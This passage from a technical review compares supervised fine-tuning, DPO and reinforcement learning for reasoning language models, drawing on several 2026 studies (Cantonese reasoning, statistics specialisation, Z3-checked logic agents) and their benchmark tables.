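Imitation and preference training have become harder to tell apart. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) surveys SFT methods that also learn from wrong solutions. One of them, RIFT, gives correct solutions a constant positive reward and incorrect ones a constant negative reward. The survey also classes Lin and Han's method as a form of SFT.

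### Repairing the damage from SFT

Training on corrected or imitated solutions can make a model lose some of its earlier abilities, and two projects from 2026 used DPO to recover them. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set out to build models that reason in Cantonese, for which they had no native reasoning traces. They continued pretraining two Qwen3 base models on Cantonese and Hong Kong text, then restored instruction following by adding the difference in weights between Qwen's finished and base models. They then applied SFT, DPO and RLVR.

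| Average on HKCanto-Eval, a multiple-choice benchmark (%) | 8B model | 30B mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 69.51 | 74.36 |
| After SFT | 48.99 | 61.90 |
| After DPO | 59.18 | 64.17 |
| After RLVR | 62.80 | 73.16 |

SFT lowered the smaller model's score by 20.52 points. A quarter of its training examples contained no reasoning, because the team wanted to keep Qwen's option of answering directly, but the model learned to skip reasoning in 64.5% of its answers. The larger model often found the right answer and then rechecked it repeatedly, and 24.9% of its benchmark responses reached the limit of 16,384 tokens.

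The preference pairs targeted the reasoning. Each SFT model wrote four answers to every prompt, two of them with an instruction to be extremely detailed. Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the answers, and the team combined its ratings with measures of length and language. A chosen answer could not reason in another language, and its final text had to be longer than the rejected answer's. This left 12,204 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 14,679 for the larger one.

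The team had at first labelled the detailed answers as better, but for the 8-billion-parameter model, Gemini rated the plain answer higher on 54.2% of prompts and the detailed one higher on only 19.9%. An instruction to write more is a poor guide to quality, unlike the wide gap in model size that Olmo 3's labels were based on.

DPO recovered 10.19 points for the smaller model, about half of what it had lost, and improved scores in all five categories. It took only 14 processor-hours, while RLVR took 441 to add another 3.62 points. In the larger model, DPO halved the share of responses that hit the token limit but raised the average score by only 2.27 points, almost all of it from MMLU.

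DPO also made the models much less likely to follow the benchmark's instruction to give only the letter of the answer. The share of responses that complied was 99% before SFT, 70% after it and 10% after DPO, though Cheng and colleagues don't say which model these figures describe. They attribute the drop to their own selection rule, which favoured longer answers and gave no credit for following the instruction. The scoring program looks for a letter at the start of a response, so the scores after DPO probably understate how many questions the models could answer correctly. In the section on Hong Kong law, 29 of the larger model's 84 answers didn't begin with a letter.

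RLVR recovered most of the larger model's remaining loss. Its reward was zero if the reasoning was missing and was cut to a tenth if the solution reasoned in standard written Chinese. Neither model received more SFT in place of DPO, so it's hard to say how much the rejected answers contributed. A better SFT mixture might have avoided the damage to the 8-billion-parameter model.

Zeng and Huang (2026), in *StatLLaMA*, had a similar experience when training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to specialise in statistics. The Instruct version scored 64.44% on GSM8K before they began. SFT on statistics lowered this score in every variant they tried. They then applied DPO to three of those variants, using pairs written by Gemini, and also to two models they had built from the base model.

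| GSM8K accuracy (%) | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct model, variant 2 | 58.53 | 57.85 |
| Instruct model, variant 3.3 | 53.60 | 57.24 |
| Instruct model, variant 3.4 | 54.59 | 58.98 |
| Base model | 33.89 | 27.90 |
| Base model with general instruction tuning | 36.47 | 26.99 |

DPO helped the two variants that SFT had damaged most. The fall in variant 2 is nine problems out of 1,319, which could easily be chance. The falls in the last two rows are much too large to be chance. Zeng and Huang suggest that a model with weak instruction following can't make use of preference signals. This explanation is less convincing for the last row, since that model had already had both general instruction tuning and SFT on statistics. Likelihood displacement is another possible cause.

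DPO changed the Instruct variants' scores on a test of statistics exam questions by at most about one question. It recovered general ability and kept the specialist knowledge from SFT. More SFT afterwards easily disrupted this result. A full pass over new questions and answers lowered variant 3.4's GSM8K score from 58.98% to 56.25%, while 150 short steps left it at 58.83%.

The recovery in both projects must have come from the preference pairs. Staying close to the reference model can't explain it, because that model was the damaged SFT model. It is less certain that pairs were necessary, since neither project tested continued SFT on the chosen answers.

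### Reliability in agents that use a logic solver

Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) did run that control in *Sequent-Prover*, published in October. They trained language models to translate problems into formal logic and check the translations with Z3, a program that tests whether a set of constraints can all be true. In the problem about Natalia's clips, a model could write that April's sales are 48, that May's are half of April's, and that the total is their sum, then add the claim that the total is not 72. Z3 would find a contradiction, which proves that the total is 72 if the model translated the question correctly.

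DeepSeek-V4 Flash, the teacher, attempted each training problem at least three times. The researchers graded an attempt gold if it reached the right answer with a meaningful formal check, silver if the answer was right but the formal support was weak, and rejected if it failed in some other way. SFT used the 10,785 gold attempts. DPO then paired gold attempts with silver or rejected attempts at the same problem, so in some pairs both answers were correct and differed only in how well the solver supported them.

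They tested Qwen models of three sizes on 7,254 problems, with four attempts at each:

| Accuracy (%) | Average attempt | At least one of four correct (pass@4) | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 85.6 | 97.0 | 64.1 |
| 4B, SFT | 96.0 | 99.5 | 89.2 |
| 4B, SFT then DPO | 97.0 | 99.8 | 91.7 |
| 27B, before training | 99.1 | 99.8 | 97.7 |
| 27B, SFT | 98.9 | 99.9 | 97.1 |
| 27B, SFT then DPO | 99.5 | 100.0 | 98.6 |

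SFT made a far larger difference to the small model than DPO did. DPO then raised the share of problems the model solved on all four attempts by 2.5 points, but raised pass@4 by only 0.3 points. It made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, and could add few new ones because pass@4 was already near 100%. With each benchmark weighted equally, the 2.5-point gain shrank to 0.8 points.

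DPO also made the agents quicker. The 27-billion-parameter model used 6,780 tokens per attempt after DPO and 7,920 after SFT alone, and it called the solver less often. Part of the reduction may come from the training data, because DPO left out any pair in which a prompt and answer together exceeded 8,192 tokens, while SFT allowed sequences twice as long.

The control replaced DPO with more SFT, using the same amount of training compute. It was run only on the 4-billion-parameter model and was tested on five harder benchmarks with 200 problems each. Stability here is the share of problems solved on all four attempts, divided by pass@4.

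| 4B model, five hard benchmarks (%) | Average attempt | pass@4 | All four correct | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5 | 71.5 | 40.9 | 57.2 |
| Continued SFT | 59.1 | 70.0 | 44.0 | 62.9 |
| SFT then DPO | 60.3 | 71.8 | 43.9 | 61.1 |

Continued SFT tied with DPO on the share of problems solved every time and had higher stability, while DPO had higher average accuracy and pass@4. With 1,000 problems, each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so none of these gaps is decisive. Continued SFT's higher stability also comes mainly from its lower pass@4, which is the denominator of the stability score.

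The result changes how to read the main comparison, because on these tests more SFT would also have produced the rise in reliability that followed DPO. The rejected attempts added at most a slightly wider range of solved problems, which is the opposite of what the larger table suggests. Continued SFT may have worked better here than in Olmo 3 because the gold attempts were still good examples for a 4-billion-parameter model to copy.

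### SFT followed by reinforcement learning

A preference stage also needs to offer an advantage over the simpler sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, studied that sequence with up to 889,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and averaged its scores over six sets of mathematics problems.

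SFT alone eventually reached 76.9 points, and reinforcement learning after it raised the score to 78.1. Reinforcement learning without SFT improved much faster at first, but a curve fitted to its progress levelled off at 74.3. Methods that mix SFT and reinforcement learning in a single stage also levelled off early on this model or became unstable, although one did well on a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics. Demonstrations mattered much more on Llama 3.2 3B, where reinforcement learning alone reached 3.0, SFT alone reached 67.7, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning reached 70.4.

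Ding and colleagues then asked when to switch. They divide the highest score that the whole sequence could reach into the score after SFT and the room that reinforcement learning still has to improve it:

$$A_{\text{post}} = P_{\text{sft}} + PL_{\text{rl}}$$

Stopping SFT early leaves more room for reinforcement learning to improve the model, but also gives it a weaker starting point. In runs with a stronger reinforcement-learning setup, switching early gave an estimated ceiling of 80.7, while ten times as much SFT computation raised it to 84.0. The recommended stopping point is when the loss on held-out solutions is within 2% of its minimum. Training slightly past that point did no harm on some data, but heavy overfitting on a set of easy problems left little room for reinforcement learning to improve the model.

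The amount of SFT data mattered most. A well-known set of 1,000 carefully chosen solutions brought the Qwen model to 74.1 points with very little compute, but the model then stopped improving. These performance ceilings are extrapolated from fitted curves, and all the solutions came from one teacher and covered one subject, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other tasks.

The study doesn't include DPO, so it can't show whether a preference stage between SFT and reinforcement learning would have improved the result. It does suggest that comparisons with a short SFT stage will overstate the benefit of the next stage. This objection applies less to Olmo 3 than to most, because further imitation had already stopped helping.
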